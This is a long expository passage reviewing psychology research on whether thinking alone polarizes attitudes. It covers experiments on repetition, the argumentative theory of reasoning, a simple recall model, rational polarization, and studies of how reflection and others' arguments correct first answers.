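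The third experiment found a similar effect for judgements unrelated to liking. The researchers showed 55 students Chinese characters in colours ranging from red through purple to blue, and the students named the colour each time. When they later rated the colours from memory, their ratings were more extreme, closer to pure red or pure blue, for the characters they had seen more often.

*Real or Artifact?* (Norris, 2011) reports two more experiments with colour judgements, in which repetition also made people more confident. Their ratings became more extreme on a numbered scale, but not on a scale made of the colour shades themselves. People who aren't sure which number matches a colour seem to choose one based on how confident they feel. Nobody can make a similar scale for dislike, so some of the polarization in attitude experiments may be a rise in confidence. Norris did not think this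 was the whole explanation, and also found some evidence that the judgements themselves changed.

Repeating an attitude to other people makes it modestly more extreme. In the first experiment in Brauer, Judd and Gliner's *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (1995), 140 students formed 35 groups of four who mostly agreed with each other. They met in pairs for a minute at a time, on a schedule that set how often each person stated a view on an issue and how often they heard about it. Each additional statement made the speaker's final attitude about 0.09 points more extreme, again out of 14. Students made an average of 2.6 statements on each issue their group agreed about, which adds up to about 0.23 points. Attitudes on those issues ended up about a point more extreme than on issues the group had not discussed, so repetition accounts for perhaps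 a quarter of the gap.

The effect of repetition was largest in groups whose members took up each other's arguments. Brauer and colleagues confirmed this in a second experiment, in which they told some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so. People thinking alone have nobody to take up their arguments, so repetition may affect them less than it affects people in a discussion.

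Repetition also can't easily explain Tesser and Cowan's results. A student can repeat "I dislike him" as often after reading eight adjectives as after reading four, but thinking polarized attitudes only after four. Liu and Latane's control group also counts against this explanation, because it expressed its attitudes repeatedly and didn't polarize. But if its members used a rating scale each time, they may have stuck to their earlier ratings, as Downing and colleagues' students apparently did.

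### What weakens or reverses the effect

Lu reports that thought polarizes attitudes less when the object is in view, although seeing the picture did not remove the effect in Tesser's experiment on paintings. The weaker effect fits the idea that people add and reinterpret beliefs as they think, since it is harder to imagine a painting as uglier than it is while looking at it.

Liberman and Chaiken found in 1991 that conflicting values also weaken the effect. Someone who wants both lower taxes and better hospitals will probably think of reasons on both sides when considering a spending plan. Lu lists two social influences with a similar moderating effect, the attitudes of an audience and a motivation to defend the attitude one ends up with. Neither applies to the man on the train, unless he expects to have to justify his opinion at work.

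Some earlier research suggests that analysing one's reasons may moderate attitudes instead of polarizing them. Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*, compared it with mere thought and distraction in an online experiment, in which 204 people gave their attitudes towards alcohol or non-organic food. On a multi-question scale, mere thought polarized attitudes slightly and analysing reasons moderated them slightly. On single questions, the two kinds of thinking had similar effects. Both polarized women's attitudes, unless Min had first prompted the women to draw on what they knew about the topic, in which case both moderated them. Neither had much effect on men. Min could not tell whether this pattern was real or an accident of the sample or the measure, so the experiment does not establish that analysing reasons reduces polarization.

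Doubts about the source of information can also reverse the effect. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Message Credibility, Need for Cognitive Closure, and Information Sufficiency*, found that thinking about a message polarized people's attitudes if the source was credible and made them milder if the source was less credible. The effect of thought also depended on whether people felt they had enough information and how strongly they wanted a definite answer.

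The evidence on personality is less consistent. Leone found that dogmatic people polarized more as they had more opportunity to think, and that having the object in view limited their polarization more than other people's. He also found more polarization among people high in objectivism, who try to base their beliefs on evidence. So valuing evidence doesn't necessarily protect people from polarizing, perhaps because they treat their own inferences as evidence. Min, however, found no sign that dogmatism or need for cognition changed the effect of mere thought.

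### When a lone thinker moves outward

Tesser and Cowan found more polarization when people knew less about someone, while Tesser and Leone found more when people were likely to know more about a topic. These results are compatible if they concern different kinds of knowledge. Tesser and Cowan's students had few facts about one imaginary person but many beliefs about how character traits go together. The women who thought about fashion had many general beliefs to apply to each item. Polarization may therefore be greatest when someone knows little about the particular case but has many general beliefs to fill the gaps with, especially if those beliefs all support the same judgment. This is a guess, because no experiment described here varied the two kinds of knowledge separately.

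On this account, the man should become most hostile if he has met his colleague only a few times and has firm views about people who interrupt. He should be more restrained if she is sitting opposite him, he admires her work, or he suspects the gossip he heard about her is unreliable. The effect of time is less predictable, because with more of it he can add complaints but may also run out of them. A ten-minute journey could leave him milder than a three-minute one if he runs out after a few minutes and begins to wonder why he has so few.

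## Theories of why lone thought should strengthen a first view

The experiments show several ways in which thinking can strengthen a person's first view, but they don't explain why the person's thoughts should favour that view. A fair review of everything the person knows would often turn up reasons against the view and make it milder. The best-known explanation, the argumentative theory of reasoning, is that people thinking alone are using an ability that evolved for disputes.

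### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the main function of reasoning is to let people persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. Psychologists have usually assumed instead that it exists to improve a person's own beliefs, mainly by correcting mistaken intuitions. Mercier and Sperber start from the premise that people depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to lies and mistakes. People therefore judge how far to trust a speaker and check whether a claim fits what they already believe. These precautions also lead them to reject some true and useful claims.

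Giving reasons can get a claim accepted when the listener wouldn't take it on trust. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), imagines a woman who plans to take subway line A. If a friend merely tells her to take line B, she may ignore him, but she will probably change her plan if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. Both benefit, because he gets his message across and she can judge it without relying only on trust. Mercier and Sperber think evolution therefore favoured people who could produce and evaluate arguments.

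If so, people should be one-sided when they produce arguments, because reasons for the other person's view won't help persuade them. Mercier also expects them to be lazy. In another of his examples, a man wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter, while his partner prefers one in Soho. He could try to anticipate every objection, such as that her commute would be longer or would fall at rush hour, but it is less work to wait and see which one she raises. Listeners, by contrast, lose out if they accept a bad argument or reject a good one, so Mercier expects them to be demanding but fair.

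Khlentzos and Stevenson, in a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's paper, object that one-sidedness is a fault even in a persuader, who needs to prepare for the other side's objections. Mercier and Landemore reply that the objection mostly applies to formal debates, where people have time to prepare. In an ordinary conversation, they argue, the other person is better placed to find the arguments for their own view.

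When two people disagree, each can therefore argue one side while both hear the whole case, but someone thinking alone hears only one side. Mercier and Landemore write that "simply thinking about a given object often produces more extreme attitudes", citing Tesser's 1978 review. People are most demanding about arguments whose conclusions they reject. The man on the train's arguments all support what he already thinks of his colleague, so he is unlikely to judge them as strictly as he would someone else's, though in principle he could.

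One-sided arguments don't have to make an attitude more extreme. A barrister who spends a week assembling the case for the defence doesn't have to become surer that her client is innocent, because she knows she was looking for only one kind of evidence. A man thinking alone about a colleague he dislikes would have to miss that his own search was just as one-sided. Mercier and Landemore suggest he might miss it because confirmation bias, unlike a lawyer's deliberate effort, works mostly unconsciously, and supporting arguments come to mind more easily. He may then conclude that there are few arguments in his colleague's favour, when he has only failed to think of them.

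### Conflict in one person and agreement in a group

Mercier and Landemore concede that reasoning alone can work when people have conflicting intuitions or make a conscious effort to take another opinion seriously. Polarization and overconfidence then weaken or disappear. This fits Liberman and Chaiken's finding that conflicting values weaken the mere thought effect. Mercier and Landemore call finding and weighing arguments on both sides by oneself internal deliberation, and they cite evidence that people get better at it after hearing others disagree.

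However, inner conflict doesn't guarantee a good answer. Mercier expects that someone torn between two intuitions will look for arguments for each and settle on the one for which more arguments come easily to mind. For example, shoppers often choose electronics with many features because paying the same price for fewer is hard to justify, and then find them complicated and less satisfying to use. A man who both likes and resents his colleague might similarly end up with whichever opinion is easier to defend.

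The theory also predicts that like-minded groups will polarize. Their members usually have partly different reasons for the opinion they share, so each hears new arguments for it, and nobody has much motive to criticise those arguments. Groups that begin divided should become more moderate. Mercier and Landemore cite experiments that found both patterns. They also cite Hansen (2003), who gave people new information about a political issue. These people learned more facts that supported their own position when they discussed the issue with family and friends, and more that supported the view they disagreed with at a weekend of organised discussion with people who held other opinions.

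These results support the claim that the mix of opinions in a group matters, but they are weaker evidence about what reasoning evolved for, because a person exposed only to arguments for one side would probably move towards that side in any case. Mercier and Landemore present the theory as a supplement to existing psychological theories, which fits this evidence. They propose a reason for the bias, while accounts such as Tesser's describe what happens in the thinker's mind.

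### The objection that reasoning is also for thinking

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that people often reason to justify what they already intuitively believe, and that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he thinks it later took on a second function, supporting reflection and decisions about the future. He argues that learning from experience only lets an animal repeat what has worked before, while people can imagine the consequences of something nobody has tried. He gives the example of political leaders, who have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the result. He also notes that people of higher general intelligence are better at solving new problems.

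In his objection, Evans also draws on his research on a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. They mostly pick cards by intuition and use reasoning to justify the choice. But more recent evidence suggests that when they can't find a justification, they may withhold the intuitive answer. If so, even a search for supporting reasons can act as a check on intuition, because the search can fail. Mercier later acknowledged that people reasoning alone sometimes revise a belief when they can't find good enough reasons to keep it.

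Mercier and Sperber answered Evans partly by defending their definition of reasoning. They use the word only for finding and evaluating reasons, and treat imagining the future as a separate ability. They also distinguish a function from a use. For example, people can play wind instruments with their mouths, but that is not why mouths evolved. They allow that private thinking may have helped people enough to count as a function of reasoning, but deny that it is the main one. *Why reason?* (2018), a review of their later book, finds the evolutionary case well made apart from a few minor complaints, and allows that reasoning may have acquired a private function afterwards.

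This leaves little of the original disagreement. Evans doesn't deny that people who reason alone tend to justify their intuitions, and Mercier and Sperber don't deny that reasoning alone is sometimes useful. The mere thought effect depends more on how often people correct themselves than on which function of reasoning evolved first.

The narrow definition of reasoning is a bigger problem if the theory is meant to explain the effect. When the man goes from "she interrupted me" to "she is arrogant", he may simply form a new belief without considering reasons, which Mercier and Sperber would call an intuitive inference. Mercier and Landemore hold that confirmation bias affects only reasoning, so if most thinking in the experiments consists of such inferences, the need to persuade others doesn't explain why that thinking is one-sided.

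Mercier and Sperber offer another explanation. A person who remembers putting his keys in his trousers looks there first, without listing the places where they aren't. In the same way, people normally work out what follows from a belief without asking whether it is true. Someone who believes his colleague is rude would therefore think of other things that rude people do. This explanation resembles Tesser's and doesn't require that reasoning evolved for argument.

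The philosopher Keith Frankish, in another commentary on Mercier and Sperber, suggests that one-sided reasoning may have a private use. People like to have settled opinions, so they may collect arguments now to stop themselves from changing their minds later. The man may think of more complaints about his colleague so that he can stop wondering what he thinks of her.

### Deliberation within one's own head

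The political theorist Goodin is more hopeful about thinking alone. He asked how millions of people could deliberate about politics when they can't all talk to each other. He suggested that each person imagine being in the position of people they have heard or read about, and ask what those people would say about a proposal. He calls this "democratic deliberation within". The man on the train could do it by asking how a friend of his colleague would explain the interruptions.

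Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), offer evidence from a citizens' jury, a small group of members of the public asked to consider a policy. The jury met in Australia in 2000 to discuss a disputed road through a rainforest. Its members first visited the site, read background material and questioned witnesses, and then formally discussed what to do. Their attitudes changed more in the first phase, which Goodin and Niemeyer say involved a good deal of internal deliberation. Three quarters of the jurors rated discussion as the least important cause of their change of mind.

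Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, reply that the jurors talked to each other during the first phase too, over lunch and when deciding what to ask the witnesses. The jurors also knew they would have to discuss the issue later, which may have made them think harder, and the wording of the questionnaire may have led them to credit information instead of discussion. These are good reasons not to treat the first phase as private thought. The first phase is even weaker evidence about the mere thought effect, since the jurors received a lot of new information.

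Landemore and Mercier think internal deliberation is possible but less likely to happen than deliberation with others. Someone thinking alone must come up with the opposing arguments, and confirmation bias makes this hard. When people imagine critics, as Goodin describes, they may find it easier to think of objections they have already heard. The man may know exactly how one of his colleague's friends would defend her, or he may never have met any of her friends.

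### A model of recalling reasons

A simple model shows how one-sided a person's thoughts must be to polarize an attitude. Suppose a woman has ten reasons in memory about a plan to close her street to cars, six for and four against. Each reason for the plan counts as +1 and each reason against it as −1. Her attitude is the average of the reasons she has recalled, and she may recall the same one more than once. If every reason is equally likely to come to mind, her average will settle near (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

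If the first three reasons she recalls are two for and one against, her first view is 1/3 (about 0.33). With more thought, she will tend to move down towards 0.2 and become more moderate. In this model, any first view based on three reasons is too extreme, because three reasons can only average −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1, all further from neutral than 0.2.

Now suppose that reasons supporting her first view come to mind twice as easily. The six reasons for the plan then count as twelve and the four against it still count as four, so reasons for the plan make up three quarters of what she recalls. Her average settles at 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and her attitude has polarized. Her neighbour has the same ten reasons in memory but happens to recall two against and one for, so he starts at −0.33. With the same bias towards his first view, the four reasons against count as eight and the six for count as six,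 so his average settles at (6 − 8)/14, or about −0.14.

| Person | First view | After long unbiased thought | After long biased thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans for the plan | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Leans against the plan | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

The neighbours would end up agreeing without bias, but with it they continue to disagree, even though they remember the same things, because they happened to think of a different three reasons first. The neighbour who leans against the plan also becomes milder, because most of the reasons in his memory favour it. His attitude would polarize only if reasons supporting his view came to mind more than three times as easily as opposing ones, whereas the woman's would polarize at anything more than one and a third times. The same bias can therefore polarize one person's attitude and moderate another's.

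The model can also represent a discussion between the two neighbours. If each contributes the same number of reasons, those reasons average about 0.18, close to the unbiased 0.2. Their biases nearly cancel, as Landemore and Mercier expect in a real disagreement. Two people who both lean for the plan would average 0.5 together, the same as either would alone. If like-minded groups polarize more than lone thinkers, averaging reasons of equal strength can't be the whole explanation.

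The political scientist John Zaller used a model of this kind to explain why people often answer the same survey question differently on different occasions. In his account, they answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. If each recall is independent, the variance of the average, which measures how much it fluctuates, equals the variance of single reasons divided by the number recalled:

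variance of the attitude = variance of single reasons / number of reasons recalled

In the unbiased example, a single reason has a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. An attitude that averages three reasons has a variance of 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.57. With twelve reasons, the variance falls to 0.08 and the standard deviation to about 0.28. More thought therefore makes a person's answers steadier, but it reduces only random error. The biased woman's answers also become steadier, but around 0.5 instead of 0.2.

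The result is different if people add up their reasons instead of averaging them. The woman's first three reasons then give her a score of 2 − 1 = 1. If she goes through the remaining seven, four for and three against, she finishes at 2, so her attitude has polarized without any bias. Her neighbour would start at −1 and also finish at 2, having changed sides. When people add their reasons, unbiased thought polarizes those whose first view agrees with most of what they remember.

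Adding up reasons can also be the right way to use them. Suppose a traffic light was equally likely to be red or green, and three witnesses, each independently right 70% of the time, report its color. If two of them say it was red, the chance that it was red is 70%. If six of ten such witnesses say red, the chance is 84%. The majority is a smaller share, but the chance depends on the difference between the two sides, which has risen from 1 to 2. Each witness should count only once, though, so someone who keeps recalling the same complaint about a colleague gains no new evidence.

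The model also shows that lists of thoughts are poor evidence of bias. In Gladding's experiment, about 69% of the beliefs people listed about an issue agreed with their initial attitude. People may have recalled supporting beliefs more easily, or they may have recalled fairly from memories in which 69% of beliefs supported that attitude. An experimenter would need to know what was in their memories to tell which happened.

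The order in which people search their memory may bias what they recall. Weber and Johnson's *Query theory* discusses a memory-based model of how people argue with themselves. In Mercier's summary, people look for reasons for each option in turn, and the first search interferes with later ones. Some experiments reversed people's answers by changing the order in which they considered the options. If the man starts by asking himself what is wrong with his colleague, he may then find it harder to remember her good points, even if he looks for them. This could happen whether or not reasoning evolved for persuasion.

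### When polarization is rational

Economists Benoît and Dubra, in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who receive the same evidence can polarize without being biased. One of their examples is an experiment by Plous (1991), in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that had briefly put American forces on higher alert. Supporters became more convinced that deterrence made the country safer, and opponents became more convinced that it didn't.

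The article was ambiguous because the warning system had failed but the safeguards had worked. It should reassure someone who thinks good safeguards matter more and alarm someone who thinks a reliable warning system matters more. This explains why two people might move apart, but not why supporters of deterrence as a group should find the story reassuring. Benoît and Dubra argue that most participants already knew about the incident. Those who knew of it and still supported deterrence probably put more weight on safeguards, so more evidence of the same kind should strengthen their view.

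Suppose a woman is 80% sure that safeguards matter more than warning systems, and starts out 50% confident that deterrence is safe. If safeguards matter more, a false alarm that officials catch in time has a 60% chance of happening when deterrence is safe and a 30% chance when it is unsafe. If warning systems matter more, these chances are reversed. For her, the chance of such an incident is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 if deterrence is safe, and 0.36 if it isn't. After one incident, she should be 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 60% confident that it is safe. The same calculation for two independent incidents gives 68%. A man who is only 20% sure that safeguards matter more would go from 50% to 40% and then to 32%. Both have reasoned correctly, and the second incident has moved them further apart.

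If this is what happens, people shouldn't polarize as a group when the evidence is of an unfamiliar kind, because their first views didn't depend on how they interpret it. Benoît and Dubra cite a 1993 paper by Miller and colleagues, in which people polarized after reading essays on capital punishment but not after reading essays on affirmative action. Miller and colleagues had no convincing explanation, but suggested that the arguments about affirmative action may have been less familiar. This is suggestive, but they weren't testing Benoît and Dubra's theory. Plous also interpreted his own results differently from Benoît and Dubra. He thought people decided that safeguards were important because they wanted to keep believing in deterrence. His data don't show whether the belief in deterrence or the view on safeguards came first.

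Benoît and Dubra's argument doesn't carry over directly to people who receive no evidence, because beliefs in their model change only when new information arrives. After the first incident, the woman should think a second one is 50% likely. A second incident would raise her confidence from 60% to 68%, and its absence would lower it to 52%. Her expected confidence therefore stays at 60%, as the martingale property of rational belief requires. Polarization appears because everyone in the experiment reads about the same incident. A person alone on a train receives no such news, so if he were ideally rational, he would have no reason to change his mind.

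Real people, however, haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know, so a memory they didn't consider the first time can act like new evidence. The man may have formed his opinion from one interruption and then remembered three similar ones on the train. If he takes interruptions as a sign of contempt, these memories should make him dislike her more, while someone who takes them as enthusiasm would like her more. Benoît and Dubra's explanation could then apply to thinking alone, because the way people interpret this kind of incident would affect both their first view and their response to the memories.

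Mere thought experiments leave less room for this. Tesser and Cowan's students had just read all the adjectives describing a person, so they had no further incidents to remember and could only draw on general beliefs about how traits go together. It may have been reasonable for a student to use those beliefs after a hasty first rating, but that wouldn't justify a more extreme rating on average unless first ratings are usually too cautious. Benoît and Dubra also limit their argument to beliefs about facts, because it is harder to say how a preference should respond to evidence. Most mere thought experiments measured preferences.

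## Tests of whether lone reasoning corrects a first answer

Most mere thought experiments measure likes and dislikes, which can't be right or wrong. Other studies have used puzzles, factual questions and news headlines, where answers usually are right or wrong. If reasoning mainly supports what a person already believes, as Mercier and Sperber argue, people who start with a wrong answer should usually keep it after more thought.

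### A fast answer and then a slow one

In the two-response method, people give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the question again and take as long as they like to answer it. Valerie Thompson noted in *Instinct vs Reason* (2010) that careful analysis can in theory overturn a quick judgement, but that people often give the answer their intuition suggested. When Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook used the method in 2011, people spent little time on the second answer and hardly ever changed the first.

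Thompson and her colleagues only told people to answer quickly, so some may have stopped to reason before the first answer. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tried to prevent this in four experiments with 419 people. In the first, they only told people to answer at once. In the second, they set a deadline of three seconds, about as long as another group had needed just to read the problems. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while they answered, which leaves less capacity for deliberate reasoning. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots.

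Each problem had a tempting wrong answer. In some, people guessed the job of a strong member of a group, which might contain 995 I.T. technicians and five boxers. Many say boxer, but technicians outnumber boxers by 199 to one, so boxer is the better guess only if fewer than about one technician in 200 is strong. In others, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically. For example, it's true that roses are flowers, but that doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water".

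The results hardly differed between the four experiments. The table shows the average share of each pattern of answers.

| First answer, then second | Group problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People changed their answer about one time in eight on the group problems and one time in ten on the logic problems. Those whose first answer was wrong corrected it 15% of the time on the group problems and 11% on the logic problems, while those whose first answer was right abandoned it 10% and 8% of the time. A chance to think raised accuracy from about 33% to 40% on the group problems and from 46% to 48% on the logic problems.

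Part of even this small gain may come from random switching. Because there were two possible answers and most first answers were wrong, accuracy on the group problems would have risen by about three points even if people had abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Bago and De Neys focused mainly on people whose first answer was right. About three quarters of the right final answers on the group problems, and seven eighths on the logic problems, were also the person's first answer. This counts against the common theory that intuition supplies the tempting answer and slow thought sometimes corrects it. Guessing doesn't explain the right first answers, because when the tempting answer was also correct, people were right both times on about 90% of the group problems and 73% of the logic problems, far more often than guessers would be. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow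 thinking*, De Neys reviewed research from several fields and found no solid ground for assuming that only deliberate thought can produce correct answers like these.

### Keeping an answer and becoming surer of it

These results fit the prediction that wrong first answers persist, but they don't show that thinking increases confidence in them. Someone who answers "boxer" twice may have been 80% sure the first time and 90% sure the second, or may have become less sure. A count of right and wrong answers shows no change in either case. The Brier score would distinguish the two cases because it takes confidence into account.

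Bago and De Neys asked people how confident they were after each answer. People who changed their answer had been about 15 points less confident in their first one, on a 100-point scale, than people who kept theirs, and they spent longer on the second. So people seem to reconsider mostly when they already have doubts. These doubts have some basis. In *Conflict, metacognition, and analytic thinking* (2014), 103 people rated their first answers as feeling less right on problems where the tempting answer conflicted with the correct one. This held for people of high and low ability.

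People who gave the same wrong answer twice were highly confident both times. Bago and De Neys compared their confidence with that of people who switched answers. That comparison doesn't show whether confidence rose between the two answers. The study also had no distraction condition, so a rise could have come from repeating the answer rather than from reasoning.

### Writing down reasons

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) varied the reasons people thought about and compared their confidence with their accuracy. Earlier studies had found that when people said they were 90% sure of an answer, they were right only about 75% of the time. Koriat and his colleagues suspected that people neglect the evidence against an answer once they have chosen it.

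The participants answered general knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose one option and gave the probability that they were right, from 50% to 100%. In the first experiment, 68 people did this for ten questions. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, including facts, vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason. They wrote roughly three reasons per question.

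In the second experiment, people chose an answer, wrote their reasons, and then gave the probability that it was correct. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, calculated as people's average stated probability minus the share of questions they got right.

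| What people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Listing all the reasons cut overconfidence by more than two thirds. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, although the rise in accuracy could be due to chance. Of the shorter tasks, only writing a contradicting reason gave a statistically reliable improvement, and that was in calibration, which Koriat and colleagues scored by comparing stated probability with the share of right answers at each level of confidence. Overconfidence on that task also fell, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, but this fall was not significant by itself.

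People found contradicting reasons hard to write. Eleven of the 66 who were asked for them wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Koriat and colleagues excluded these people, but the improvement remained significant with them included. The group that wrote one of each showed no significant improvement, perhaps because the contradicting reason often just qualified the supporting one. For example, someone might write that they remember a Roman story about the Sabines, and then that their memory of it is poor, which is no reason to think that the Sabines lived in India. Asking a further 44 people to write their reasons before choosing made no difference.

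In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the rated strength of the first reason they gave for their chosen answer (a correlation of .66, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their confidence had almost no relation to the strength of the reasons against that answer or for the other one.

Writing a supporting reason didn't make people more confident. Their average stated probability was 72.2% without a reason and 71.6% with one. If thinking polarizes views by adding agreeable reasons, one might expect confidence to rise. Koriat and colleagues think it didn't because people already think of a supporting reason when they judge how sure they are. If so, the one-sided thinking happens before anyone tells a person to think harder, and another supporting reason adds little. But writing one reason about the Sabines takes less thought than spending 90 seconds on a person one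 dislikes, so the experiment isn't a close test of the mere thought effect.

Listing reasons one might be wrong doesn't always improve a judgment. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case were no better calibrated than lawyers who didn't. The outcomes were partly within the lawyers' control, so they may have treated each reason as a problem they could solve.

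### Reasons in moral decisions

Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, but researchers can still test whether reasons change people's choices. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in a dilemma. The participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both, and chose again.

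Most people kept their first decision whichever reasons they read. Those who read only opposing reasons changed it more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. The first decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably, which Stanley and colleagues think partly explains why so few changed.

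That last finding seems to conflict with the argumentative theory, which predicts that people judge other people's arguments fairly, but the ratings may reflect the values behind the first choice. A person who thinks that saving more lives matters most will choose the option that saves more lives and find the argument for it stronger, even if the choice itself didn't distort the rating. The study is also a weak test of thinking alone, because the researchers supplied the reasons.

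Evidence from other studies of dilemmas is mixed. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that thinking about their reasons changed people's judgements by making them more sensitive to moral norms. This moved people towards one kind of answer rather than strengthening whatever each person thought first.

People also change their moral judgements for no apparent reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Many of the changes between the first and second occasions didn't last, and people who had changed once were more likely to change again. People who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it accounted for only a small share of the changes.

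### Time to think about false headlines

Thinking helped more when people judged the news. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used the two-response method to test two theories of why people believe false political headlines. The first is that people use careful thought to defend their political identity, so more thought should make them more likely to believe headlines that suit their party and less likely to believe the rest, whether or not they are true. The second is that people believe false headlines because they haven't thought enough, so more thought should help them tell true from false.

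The main experiment had 1,012 American participants recruited online. Each judged 16 headlines taken from social media, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. About 600 people judged each headline twice, answering yes or no to whether it accurately described a real event. They gave their first answer within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, and their second with no time limit or memory task. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, at their own pace. Bago and colleagues preregistered their sample size and main analyses.

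After thinking, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The gap in belief between true and false headlines widened by a factor of about 1.4 in odds. People believed headlines that suited their own party slightly more than other headlines, both before and after thinking. The estimated effect of thinking on this preference was almost exactly zero, and the margin of error makes a change of more than about a fifth in the odds unlikely. An earlier experiment with 623 people and politically neutral headlines also found that thinking helped people tell true from false.

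The comparison with people who answered once, with time to think, is even less favourable to the first theory. People under pressure believed more false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured, and fewer true headlines that favoured the opposing party.

However, a hasty first answer seemed to limit how much further thinking helped. People who had first answered under pressure remained worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people who had answered once at leisure. This held for neutral headlines and those that suited the other party, but not for headlines that suited the person's own party, an exception Bago and colleagues don't fully explain. The effect resembles entrenchment, but it came from committing to an early answer, and the further thinking itself moved people towards the truth.

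A few features of the experiment probably made thinking look more effective than it is. Seven seconds was the average time a separate group took to read a headline, so slower readers may have given their first answer before they had finished, and some of the improvement may come from reading the headline in full. Participants also initially believed few of the false headlines, so the sample may have lacked the people who are most easily fooled. Finally, people can check a headline against what they know about politics, while the man on the train has little comparable knowledge for checking whether his colleague is arrogant.

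The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that thinking generally makes people more partisan about facts, but weaker evidence against the mere thought effect. Participants could only answer yes or no, so Bago and colleagues could not have detected a shift from mild doubt to complete certainty in somebody who rejected a headline both times. They also note that other theories of biased reasoning, including the argumentative theory, may make different predictions from the theory they tested.

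### Meeting someone else's argument

People who keep a wrong answer may be defending it or may be unable to find the right one. If they are defending it, they should resist a good argument against it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people such arguments in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. After each answer, the student read a printed argument from an earlier participant. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer adopted that answer in 18 of 40 cases (45%). Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer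 kept their own answer in all 35 cases.

The second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 215 people recruited online, only 19 solved the puzzle alone. Another 166 gave the usual wrong answer, and 39% of these changed their minds after reading one argument. Nearly all who did could then explain the solution.

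By contrast, in pilot studies only about 5% of people changed their answer while writing a justification for it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 5% isn't limited to people who began with a wrong answer. A good argument also contains the solution, which the lone thinker lacked. Still, the size of the gap suggests that people kept the wrong answer mainly because they hadn't thought of the right argument. If they had been determined to defend their answer, far fewer would have given it up when shown a good argument.

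To check that people were responding to the logic, Trouche and colleagues altered the puzzle so that there really was no way to tell, and showed people the same arguments, which were now invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded. In another check, the researchers picked arguments at random from those that earlier participants had written, in case the ones they had chosen themselves were unusually persuasive. In that check, 49% of the people who were wrong changed their minds.

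People who were more confident in a wrong answer were no less likely to change it. Among those who gave the usual wrong answer to the puzzle about Linda, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. People who were more confident in their reason for the answer were more likely to change than the rest (46% against 30%). Over a third of those who were wrong had rated their confidence at the top of the scale. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough for people to see at once that it was right, before they could invent objections. People can therefore easily give up an answer they reached alone, even with extreme confidence, at least when a short argument is enough to refute it.

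In groups, people with the right answer usually persuaded the others. Among 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the puzzle about Linda when working alone, and 63% solved it after discussing it in small groups. All 11 groups in which at least one member had been right adopted that member's answer, even though in four of them someone else had been the most confident. Trouche and colleagues left out one other group, which had rejected the right answer on the sensible ground that some people, such as widowers, may be neither married nor unmarried.

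The same happened on two of three arithmetic problems that French ten-year-olds discussed. On the third, about a stamp collector, only 8 of the 13 groups where somebody had found the right answer settled on it, and the most confident children often prevailed. Trouche and colleagues think that some children who understood the problem may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

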